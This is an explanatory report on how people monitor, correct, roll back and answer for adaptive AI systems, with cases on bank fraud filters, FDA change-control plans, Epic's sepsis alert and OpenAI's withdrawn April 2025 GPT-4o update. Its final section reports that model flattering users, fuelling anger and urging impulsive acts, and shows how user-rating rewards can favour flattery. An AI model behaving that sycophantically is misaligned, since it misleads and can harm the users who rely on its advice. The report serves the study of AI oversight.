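# Accountability and Human Control of Adaptive AI Systems in Use

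## Adaptive AI systems and the ways people keep control of them

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after deployment. The change may come from retraining on new data, an update, stored memory, or actions that the system selects to fit the situation. Anyone who relies on such a system needs some way to notice when it changes for the worse, correct it, and explain what happened.

In an invented example, a software company sells a bank a filter that scores every outgoing payment for signs of fraud. Payments with a high score wait until a clerk releases or refuses them. Every Sunday the company retrains the filter on the past month's payments and installs the new version. One Tuesday the filter holds a customer's rent payment. The clerk has two hundred other payments to get through, so he goes along with the score and refuses the payment, and the landlord charges the customer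 a late fee. By the time the customer complains, five weeks later, the company has replaced that version of the filter five times.

The company is the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the bank is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The clerk is the individual operator. The customer is the affected person, who had no say in any of this. The bank is doing continuous monitoring if it counts held payments every day and has set a number at which somebody must look into the filter. The clerk's review is a form of human oversight, and it would have been an override if he had released the rent despite the score. Going back to an earlier Sunday's filter would be a rollback, but it would not undo the late fee. Accountability concerns who has to explain the refusal, moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for it, and liability concerns who must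 pay, and the answers can differ.

### How a deployed system changes

Scheduled retraining like the bank's is common in industry, and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) calls deciding when to retrain a ubiquitous problem. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers described retraining anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none of them reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One engineer's training run took three to four hours, so the team started the next run when the last one finished. A later study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), also found that intervals were chosen arbitrarily, and noted that a model retrained monthly may be stale, while one retrained hourly may learn from data that nobody has yet checked.

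*Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example at Meta, where a service predicts how fast a computing job will run on each available type of hardware. Every night the service retrains on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, holding back the most recent day for testing. It then publishes a new version, and a pointer directs the rest of Meta's software to load it, so the new model goes live without any change in code. The jobs the service places become training data for the next night. This feedback loop probably does little harm when the outcome is a measured speed. It is more worrying at the bank, which never learns whether a payment it refused was honest. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) warns that feedback can mask errors in this way, and gives predictive policing as an example.

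A system that learns during use adjusts itself case by case, without a separate release. Reliable figures on how common this is are hard to find. In *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) neither assume nor recommend learning during use, partly because the true diagnosis often arrives long after the prediction. They use "learning" to mean planned updates, recalibration and drift. A system's behavior can also change through stored memory. Developers still usually build software agents that reset after each task, according to Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) in *Always-On Agents*, but an agent that keeps preferences and past results can behave differently a month later without retraining. A summary it wrote months ago can even outweigh new evidence.

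Drift can make a model less accurate even when nobody changes the model. A bank's fraud filter, for example, can get worse when fraudsters change tactics or when the bank takes on thousands of students whose payments look unusual. A fixed model affected by drift is not, strictly speaking, adaptive. But drift is a major reason providers retrain models, and a deployer who sees only the results may have trouble telling whether a bad update or a change in the world made them worse.

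Agents also vary in the steps they take from one run to the next, even though the model inside may stay the same for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of traffic from the company's own Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that an agent given exactly the same task twice may produce different results. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of unbroken work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

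### Watching, stepping in and switching off

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working use. They sort it by subject: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Some of the experts at NIST's 2025 workshops complained that it was unclear what should happen after a monitor flagged an anomaly. Continuous monitoring therefore has to include set limits that trigger action, as well as repeated measurement of inputs, outputs and results. It can pause between measurements. Lee and colleagues use "continuous" for checks that are ongoing, repeated and tied to triggers. A hospital can do little more than this while it waits for diagnoses to come in.

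Human oversight means that people watch a system in use and have the knowledge and authority to correct, override or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that the ability to intervene depends on understanding enough to see that action is needed and having enough influence to carry it out.

Manheim and Homewood would call part of this control instead of oversight. In their scheme, control is operational, takes place before or during use, and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A hard limit on the size of payment that the filter may hold is control, and so is the clerk's decision on the rent. A monthly audit of refusals and the customer's right to appeal are oversight. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly,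 for a "control and safety layer" that includes intervening on the spot. The narrower definition is still useful because a bank can audit its refusals well and still have no control over a payment as it is processed.

People can exercise this power more or less closely. In the closest arrangement, known as a human in the loop, a person approves every decision. This gives the person a say each time but creates a bottleneck, and Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) add in *Let Me Take Over* that the person may lack the information or options to use that say effectively. Manheim and Homewood argue that jobs that consist of approving a result the computer has already reached lend "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. The clerk with two hundred payments to clear is close to that position. He is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output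 despite evidence against it.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a supervisor watches and interrupts when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users moved towards this arrangement as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of vigilance. That may well be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed, and 17% of the interruptions in its sample happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

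Some processes, such as a car's fuel injection, also happen too fast for people to supervise in real time. Manheim and Homewood think people can't supervise language models' code changes to complex software in real time either, because even the developers often do not understand what such changes will do.

Command is the form of control furthest from the individual decision. It means deciding whether the system runs at all, for what purposes and under which rules. At the bank, this is the job of the managers who bought the filter. They also have to notice when a change has made the supervision below them useless. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over, but whose owner then uses it to transport children, who cannot. A retrained filter that holds ten times as many payments would undermine the clerk's review in much the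 same way, even though his instructions stayed the same.

### Restoring a version and undoing its effects

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a change to a system or an effect of its actions. Changes to the system are usually easier to undo. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* describes engineers who kept old models as a fallback so that they could restore performance quickly. At Meta, switches let engineers turn off the hardware predictions for one type of job at a time. The bank could likewise restore an earlier filter, perhaps within minutes, but that would not undo the late rent payment.

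*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own state (its context and accumulated information) from the state of the world it has altered, and treats the world as the critical part. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring that world exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The refused rent fails the third condition because the landlord has already charged the fee.

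When people cannot undo an effect, they can sometimes compensate for it with an action that offsets the effect without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification; refunding a late fee would be another. The paper contrasts this with clearing a draft text field, which leaves no trace, and with deleting an account archive, which nobody can put right. A backup can restore a deleted file, but disclosure is especially hard to reverse because readers cannot be made to forget what they saw in a leaked file.

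Restoring a file can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a later writer change a file after an agent edited it, then tried several ways to recover the original. Putting back the whole saved copy restored the original text but erased the later writer's work. A merge kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs and deferred when they overlapped. The files were small and synthetic, so the tests show how the damage happens but not how often.

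The evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions is weak. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions to be irreversible, or about 8,000. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 agent tools, about a fifth, in their least recoverable class. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first counts actions taken and the second counts available tools, some of which agents may rarely use. But Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original label. In most of the mismatches, the review rated the tool's effects as harder to undo.

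These ways of keeping control depend on somebody noticing a problem in time. Manheim and Homewood observe that banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction if they catch it soon enough.

### Who answers for an error

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Methnani and colleagues list courts, professional bodies, parliaments, independent auditors and the public as examples. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. A person normally deserves blame only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it is strict when the injured person does not have to prove fault.

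At the bank, accountability, liability and blame can easily fall on different parties. A manager may have to justify the refusal to a regulator. The bank may owe the customer her fee even if everyone there was careful. The clerk, who had only a few seconds to decide, may deserve very little of the blame but get most of it. Madeleine Elish calls an operator in that position a moral crumple zone. When nobody seems to have had enough control or foresight to be blamed fairly, writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap.

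Change makes each of these questions harder to settle. The version that made the error may no longer exist. Meta keeps its nightly models for a limited time, and Askari and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce an old result from them after that. The bank's tests are also out of date, because any checks it ran before buying the filter covered a version that is now many Sunday updates old. Lee and colleagues call this a temporal friction, in which performance shifts after approval in ways the original validation did not capture. Even a current test would be incomplete, because most testing before release takes place in controlled settings.

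Several parties also influence which payments the filter holds, and each sees only its own part. The company retrained the filter, the bank chose the score at which it holds a payment, and the clerk's past refusals may have gone into the training data as examples of fraud. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers have only partial information about a system in use, and that privacy law or promises to customers may stop them from pooling their logs.

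Reconstructing an error therefore depends on records kept beforehand. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what an investigator would need. This includes the exact versions of the model and the software around it, settings such as the random seed, the complete inputs, and the complete outputs with their timestamps. The inputs include the developer's standing instructions and any outside material the system read. A change log should state what data and methods went into each new version. For an agent, the investigator also needs the state of each tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. In severe cases, investigators may have to rerun the same version in the same environment, so someone must have kept both.

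For the refused rent, the relevant records are the version number on that Tuesday, the payment details as the filter received them, the score, and the threshold then in force. Keeping records for longer has to be weighed against privacy and cost. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for inputs and outputs, and up to two years where it detects a breach of its usage policies. They suggest longer storage where errors are more likely or more serious. Under a 30-day rule, the bank would have deleted its records before the customer complained.

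Their list mostly covers the machine's part in the event. Methnani and colleagues argue that an audit must also cover the decisions and actions of the people around the system. For the clerk, that means recording what he saw on his screen, how long he had, whether he could have released the payment, and what he chose. Without this record, the bank can prove that a person refused the rent payment, but not that he was in a position to approve it.

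## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

In the invented example, the software company installs a new fraud filter at the bank every Sunday without asking permission. A company that sells medical software in the United States generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and wait for an answer before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If it wants to retrain its model every few months, it could have to apply each time.

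When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA explained how to use them for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, reported that the 2025 edition dropped references to Biden-era AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the 2025 edition includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text does.

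FDA staff called the plans "a fully optional mechanism" in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), and a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change. The 2024 guidance gives no count of devices with a plan, but FDA notes that most of the applications with plans it had reviewed were for machine learning devices. The agency names the plan in each device's authorization letter, so someone could count these devices from its records.

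### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same type, to accept images from a new make of scanner, or to improve results for a group of patients on whom it had little data at first. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to release updates, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software itself will apply each update. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, even for a device that adapts continuously during use, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how much they can change the device. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

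The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance and release each update. The manufacturer fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test and inflate its score. FDA also asks for a comparison with both the original device and the latest version. Comparing only with the latest version would allow a slow decline. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy against the previous version, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points.

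In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how its tests address those risks. It must also consider the changes together, since one update may affect how another works.

### From plan to released update

The FDA illustrates the scheme with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor. It sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms while still catching instability about as often as before.

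To pass, the retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, may fall below the original's by no more than a set margin. FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that the new model's true sensitivity is very unlikely to be under 88%. Even if the new model also scored 90%, the test would need about 600 episodes of instability to rule out a true sensitivity below 88% with a 5% risk of error.

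In FDA's first scenario, the manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires, and the model passes. The manufacturer then updates the labeling with the new performance figures, tells users about the change and records it in its quality system, the procedures it must follow when designing and making devices. It can release the update without a new submission to FDA.

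In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's stated uses, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not mention prediction and contained no method for testing it. A nurse would also have to respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm about a patient who is already unstable.

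A planned change can also require a new submission if the manufacturer departs from its protocol. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer planned to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but had to use a different reference standard (the way each patient's true condition is defined) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer has to apply again, however well the new model performs. FDA generally considers a device that departs from its plan "adulterated and misbranded", and may seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

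If a planned change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. FDA wants the protocol to include this commitment. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, as a fault in the testing equipment presumably would be. That exception is reasonable, but it lets the manufacturer judge its own failure, and repeated attempts on the same test data make a lucky pass more likely. FDA therefore asks how the manufacturer will prevent bias when it reuses test data.

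FDA says less about a bad update that passes its tests and reaches hospitals. It asks manufacturers, in an appendix of questions, whether they will have criteria or a plan for a rollback, "if applicable". It also expects them to monitor safety and performance as updates go out, and asks any manufacturer without a risk-based monitoring plan to explain why it does not need one. But the guidance sets no error rate at which a manufacturer must investigate and no deadline for doing so. FDA can be stricter with a particular device, because the 2022 law lets it require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under its plan.

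FDA's recommendations on notice to users are more detailed. The labeling should explain that the device uses machine learning, has an authorized plan for updates, and may perform differently after an update. After each change, users should be able to learn how well the current version performs, what data the manufacturer used and how it made the change. FDA also asks whether users will be able to read this information before they install an update, and whether they can refuse the update. A hospital that learns of an update only after it is installed has little chance to prepare its staff.

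The quality rules FDA cites require manufacturers to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release. The customer's complaint about her rent, made after five weeks, would have fallen well within that period.

### Why many makers freeze learning, and the European rule

Despite this route, many medical AI systems stop learning when they go on sale. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, write that manufacturers switch learning off to avoid having to seek FDA approval again, which removes "the risk along with the potency." They add that the money and paperwork involved almost always deter retraining after deployment. Their perspective article draws partly on ongoing fieldwork in hospitals and does not count how many manufacturers switch learning off. Still, their explanation is plausible, because a plan saves the manufacturer from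 repeated applications but not from the cost of new patient data, expert diagnoses and a separate test set for each change. The 600 episodes of instability in the alarm example would take a long time to collect from a few intensive care units.

Freezing the model also keeps a hospital from relying on test results for a version no longer in use, which was the bank's problem. If each hospital's copy learned by itself, there would soon be hundreds of versions, each with its own errors. But a frozen model cannot learn from its mistakes, so a manufacturer may see its device repeat an avoidable error until the company has gathered enough evidence for the next version.

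Limiting what a device may do is another way to contain the risk. Raz and colleagues give the example of ChestLink, software for reading X-rays that received European certification in 2022 and may write reports without a doctor only for healthy patients. They argue that a version learning from all cases under doctors' supervision could have shown how much benefit is lost through this restriction. Such a trial might show this, but it would also expose patients to the errors the restriction is meant to prevent.

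Other countries have also started to use change plans, and Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) refers to their "burgeoning global adoption". The European Union has a comparable rule in Article 43(4) of its AI Act. High-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must go through a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and they need a new assessment after any substantial modification. When a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

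The basic approach is the same as in the United States, but the Act gives less detail about how to carry it out. The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. The article itself has no equivalent of FDA's protocol, with its separate test data and comparison with the original device. The assessor may also be different. FDA reviews the plan in the United States, while European medical devices that need outside review go to a notified body, an organization that a government has designated to carry out assessments. Device makers must also follow the EU's separate rules on changes to medical devices.

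It is less clear whether the exception covers a frozen model that its provider retrains and releases once a year, since such a model does not learn while in use. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, so a planned annual update would probably not need reassessment anyway. Lee and colleagues still consider the European route comparatively rigid and expect the paperwork to slow updates. The Act also requires those who use the system to provide human oversight.

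Neither scheme deals well with changes that nobody planned. Lee and colleagues point out that FDA's plans provide less structure for drift, which they expect to cause much of the risk. Freezing a model does not stop drift, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners, so somebody has to keep measuring how well the model works.

### Checking a device in use

A hospital can check what goes into the model, what comes out of it, and what later happens to the patients. Input checks compare recent data with the data the manufacturer used to train or test the model. For the intensive care alarm, a hospital might look each week at patients' ages, the range of their blood pressures and the share of missing readings. A sudden jump in missing readings could mean a sensor has come loose or a software update has changed the data format. These checks are quick because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis.

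Checks on a model's inputs can also mislead. A change in the inputs, known as data drift, may do no harm if the model handles the new patients just as well. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, which can ruin a model's accuracy while the inputs look much the same. For example, if a hospital started giving a drug that slows the heart, a normal pulse would be less reassuring, although the range of pulses might barely change.

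Output checks track what the model produces, such as the number of alarms per hundred patients. They can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for in the inputs, but they can't show whether the alarms are right. More alarms could mean that the model has got worse or that the patients are sicker.

Only outcome checks measure errors directly, and they need labels, the correct answers to compare with the model's results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, reports that labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore use shifts in inputs and outputs as stand-ins. The review also cites an earlier survey of monitoring in healthcare that found little evidence or practical guidance on how to do it.

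A hospital that evaluates diagnostic software using only cases with known outcomes will learn much more about false alarms than about missed disease. If the software marks a skin lesion as suspicious, a doctor will probably order a biopsy and learn within weeks whether the software was right. If it marks a lesion as harmless, the patient may go home without further tests, and another hospital may discover a missed cancer years later.

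Even when labels do arrive, it takes time to gather enough of them. Suppose a device makes errors in 2% of cases, and one day the rate rises to 4%. The hospital wants a test that will raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and will detect a doubling 80% of the time if it has happened. The usual formula for the number of labeled cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390.

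The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% that the hospital chose. The square roots measure how much an error count varies by chance at each rate, and the denominator is the difference that the test has to detect. In 390 cases, the hospital would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 13 or more errors.

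If the hospital labels 10 cases a day, it needs 39 days to collect enough cases. If each label arrives 30 days after the case, the test will be complete about 69 days after the change. By then, a device that handles 100 cases a day will have processed about 6,900 cases and made about 276 errors, 138 more than it would have made at the old rate. The test also has a one in five chance of missing the change.

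More labeling helps only up to a point. If staff labeled all 100 cases a day, they would have enough cases after about four days, but they would still have to wait 30 days for the results. The alarm would come after about 34 days and 68 extra errors. Since 60 of those errors would occur during the 30-day wait, confirming diagnoses faster would then prevent more errors than adding reviewers.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the test begins on the day the errors increase. In practice nobody knows that day, and including cases from before it makes the change harder to detect. The hospital could repeat the test every day, but this would raise the false alarm rate above 5% unless it used a method designed for repeated checks. Changes that affect only a small group of patients are even harder to detect. If the errors doubled only in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the hospital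 would collect one relevant label a day and would need about 420 days to notice. FDA asks manufacturers how they will identify changes in performance for particular groups, but doing this well may require far more labels than a single hospital can supply.

Treatment creates a further problem, because a useful alert changes the outcome that people later use to judge it. Suppose software warns that 100 patients are likely to develop a dangerous infection, and 20 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics early and prevent 10 of the infections. The records now show 10 infections after 100 warnings, so the software appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 20%, and it would look even less accurate if the doctors had prevented more. If the manufacturer retrains on these records, the new model may rate such patients as low risk and stop warning about them.

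The error can also go the other way. If an alert leads a doctor to order blood tests and antibiotics, and the hospital's definition of the disease partly depends on those orders, the alert helps to create the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. A hospital can avoid both problems by running the software silently for a while, recording its warnings without showing them to anyone. It can also show the warnings for a random half of patients and compare how the two groups fare. Withholding warnings is harder to justify once doctors believe they work, and a silent test done before launch will go out of date.

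### The Epic sepsis alert

A sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, raised many of these difficulties. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Epic's model calculated a risk score from the patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic did not take the model through FDA review, so it never had the protections of a change plan.

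Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A coin toss would be right half the time, or 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

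The study measured a poor fit between the model and one hospital system rather than a decline over time. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but suddenly many patients had a fever from a virus. The hospital's committee in charge of clinical AI made the decision.

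This was clearly visible in the outputs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% as the first COVID-19 patients arrived, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A daily count would have caught this within days, long before anyone could have reviewed enough records to establish the error rate. Some COVID-19 patients were in real danger, however, so the count could not show how many of the new alerts were wrong, and Michigan had to act on a strong suspicion.

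In later evaluations, the model's performance depended heavily on where and how it was measured. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) reported scores from 0.55 to 0.73 on the same scale across nine hospitals in one network. A hospital could not safely assume that a neighbor's result would apply to its own patients, even if both belonged to the same network.

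Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan's data in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The model scored 0.62 when they counted all its predictions until a patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then, doctors had often recognized the problem and ordered tests or treatment. When the researchers left out predictions made after those orders, the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from patients whom doctors had already begun to treat.

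The alert may still have been useful in some hospitals. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial in a Cleveland emergency department, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*. The warnings went to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and to nobody for the others. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the following four weeks. The trial had only about 600 patients, and it tested the alert together with the pharmacists' response. A mediocre model may well help when someone has time to act on each warning. Random assignment also avoided the problem of treatment changing the outcome, because the researchers compared the two groups' results instead of judging whether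 each alert was correct.

The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. The studies above tested the earlier version. Local training could reduce the differences between hospitals, but each hospital would then have its own model to check.

### Who answers for what

Under a change plan, the manufacturer's responsibilities are the easiest to identify. It chooses the planned changes, collects the data, runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. If the intensive care alarm misses a patient after an update, the manufacturer should be able to produce the test results and show that it followed its protocol. It also has to track and deal with harmful events. Lee and colleagues observe that the American approach places a great deal of trust in manufacturers to monitor themselves.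 Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for problems in a product that is selling well.

The hospital is often the only party that can see both the alarm and what happened to the patient, yet FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers and gives hospitals no monitoring duties. Raz and colleagues find that hospitals often have to invent their own methods for checking and adjusting AI systems. Michigan had researchers who could test the sepsis model and a committee that could turn it off. A small hospital may have neither, and it may take months to see enough patients to detect a doubling of errors. Raz and colleagues propose shared registries where manufacturers, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors would pool results. Pooling would shorten the wait for enough labels, especially for smaller groups of patients, but averaging the results could hide differences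 between hospitals like those Lyons and colleagues found.

The clinician is responsible for the decision about each patient, and a doctor who ignores a clear alarm or follows an absurd recommendation may deserve blame. But Raz and colleagues describe physicians who have in effect become the software's quality testers, working out for themselves where it is reliable and where it raises too many alerts. A doctor may notice that the alarm has become annoying, but she is unlikely to notice that it now misses 4% of cases instead of 2%, because she sees too few cases and the software gives no alert when it misses one. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a decline that a hospital would need 69 days of systematic checking to detect.

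FDA is accountable for accepting the plan. The agency does not intend to re-review changes that a manufacturer makes under the plan, even when the manufacturer later submits a new application for the same device, so the pass mark matters a great deal. In the intensive care example, which uses invented numbers, FDA would have agreed in advance that the alarm may miss up to 20 more unstable patients in every 1,000 in exchange for fewer false alarms. This may be a good trade, because nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. But if one of those 20 patients dies, the manufacturer, the hospital and the nurse may all have followed their rules, and the family would have to ask FDA why it considered the margin acceptable.

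According to Sterne Kessler's *FDA Issues Draft Guidances for AI Use in Medical Devices*, the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a response and how people interact with the devices. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

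## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company planned and tested the update before releasing it, and did not need a regulator's permission. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days.

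Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI. The company published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the withdrawal, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The longer post covers the training, the tests and the choice to launch.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The new version was therefore in general use for about four days.

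According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

### How user ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI makes these updates by training a finished model further. Staff first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it.

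The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user writes that he is going to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One possible answer asks what he will live on if the restaurant fails, and another calls the plan brave. The main signal gives the careful answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. The signal based on user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the scores are

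careful: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70
flattering: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

If the main signal counts for 50%, the careful answer scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.65. The two tie when the main signal counts for 60%, and below that weight training rewards the flattering answer more.

Suppose engineers make three changes, each of which takes ten percentage points from the main signal's share. Testing any one change alone leaves the share at 70%, and the careful answer still wins, but combining all three lowers the share to 50%, and it loses. OpenAI's early assessment was similar, though it published no weights. It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the balance. FDA asks device manufacturers to assess planned changes together because of this kind of risk.

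User ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate an answer within moments, long before they know whether the advice was good. A hospital may wait a month to learn whether its software was right about a patient, but OpenAI will probably never learn what happened to the restaurant. The thumbs-up stays in its data as a sign of success.

In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users soon regret, but it may help less with a lonely user who comes to depend on the chatbot, because the user could be satisfied for months.

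OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, because it had collected them for about two years.

### The checks before release

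OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored questions before any user sees it. These cover subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged such behavior. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet turned that research into a test for new releases.

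Expert testers also spent time talking with the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

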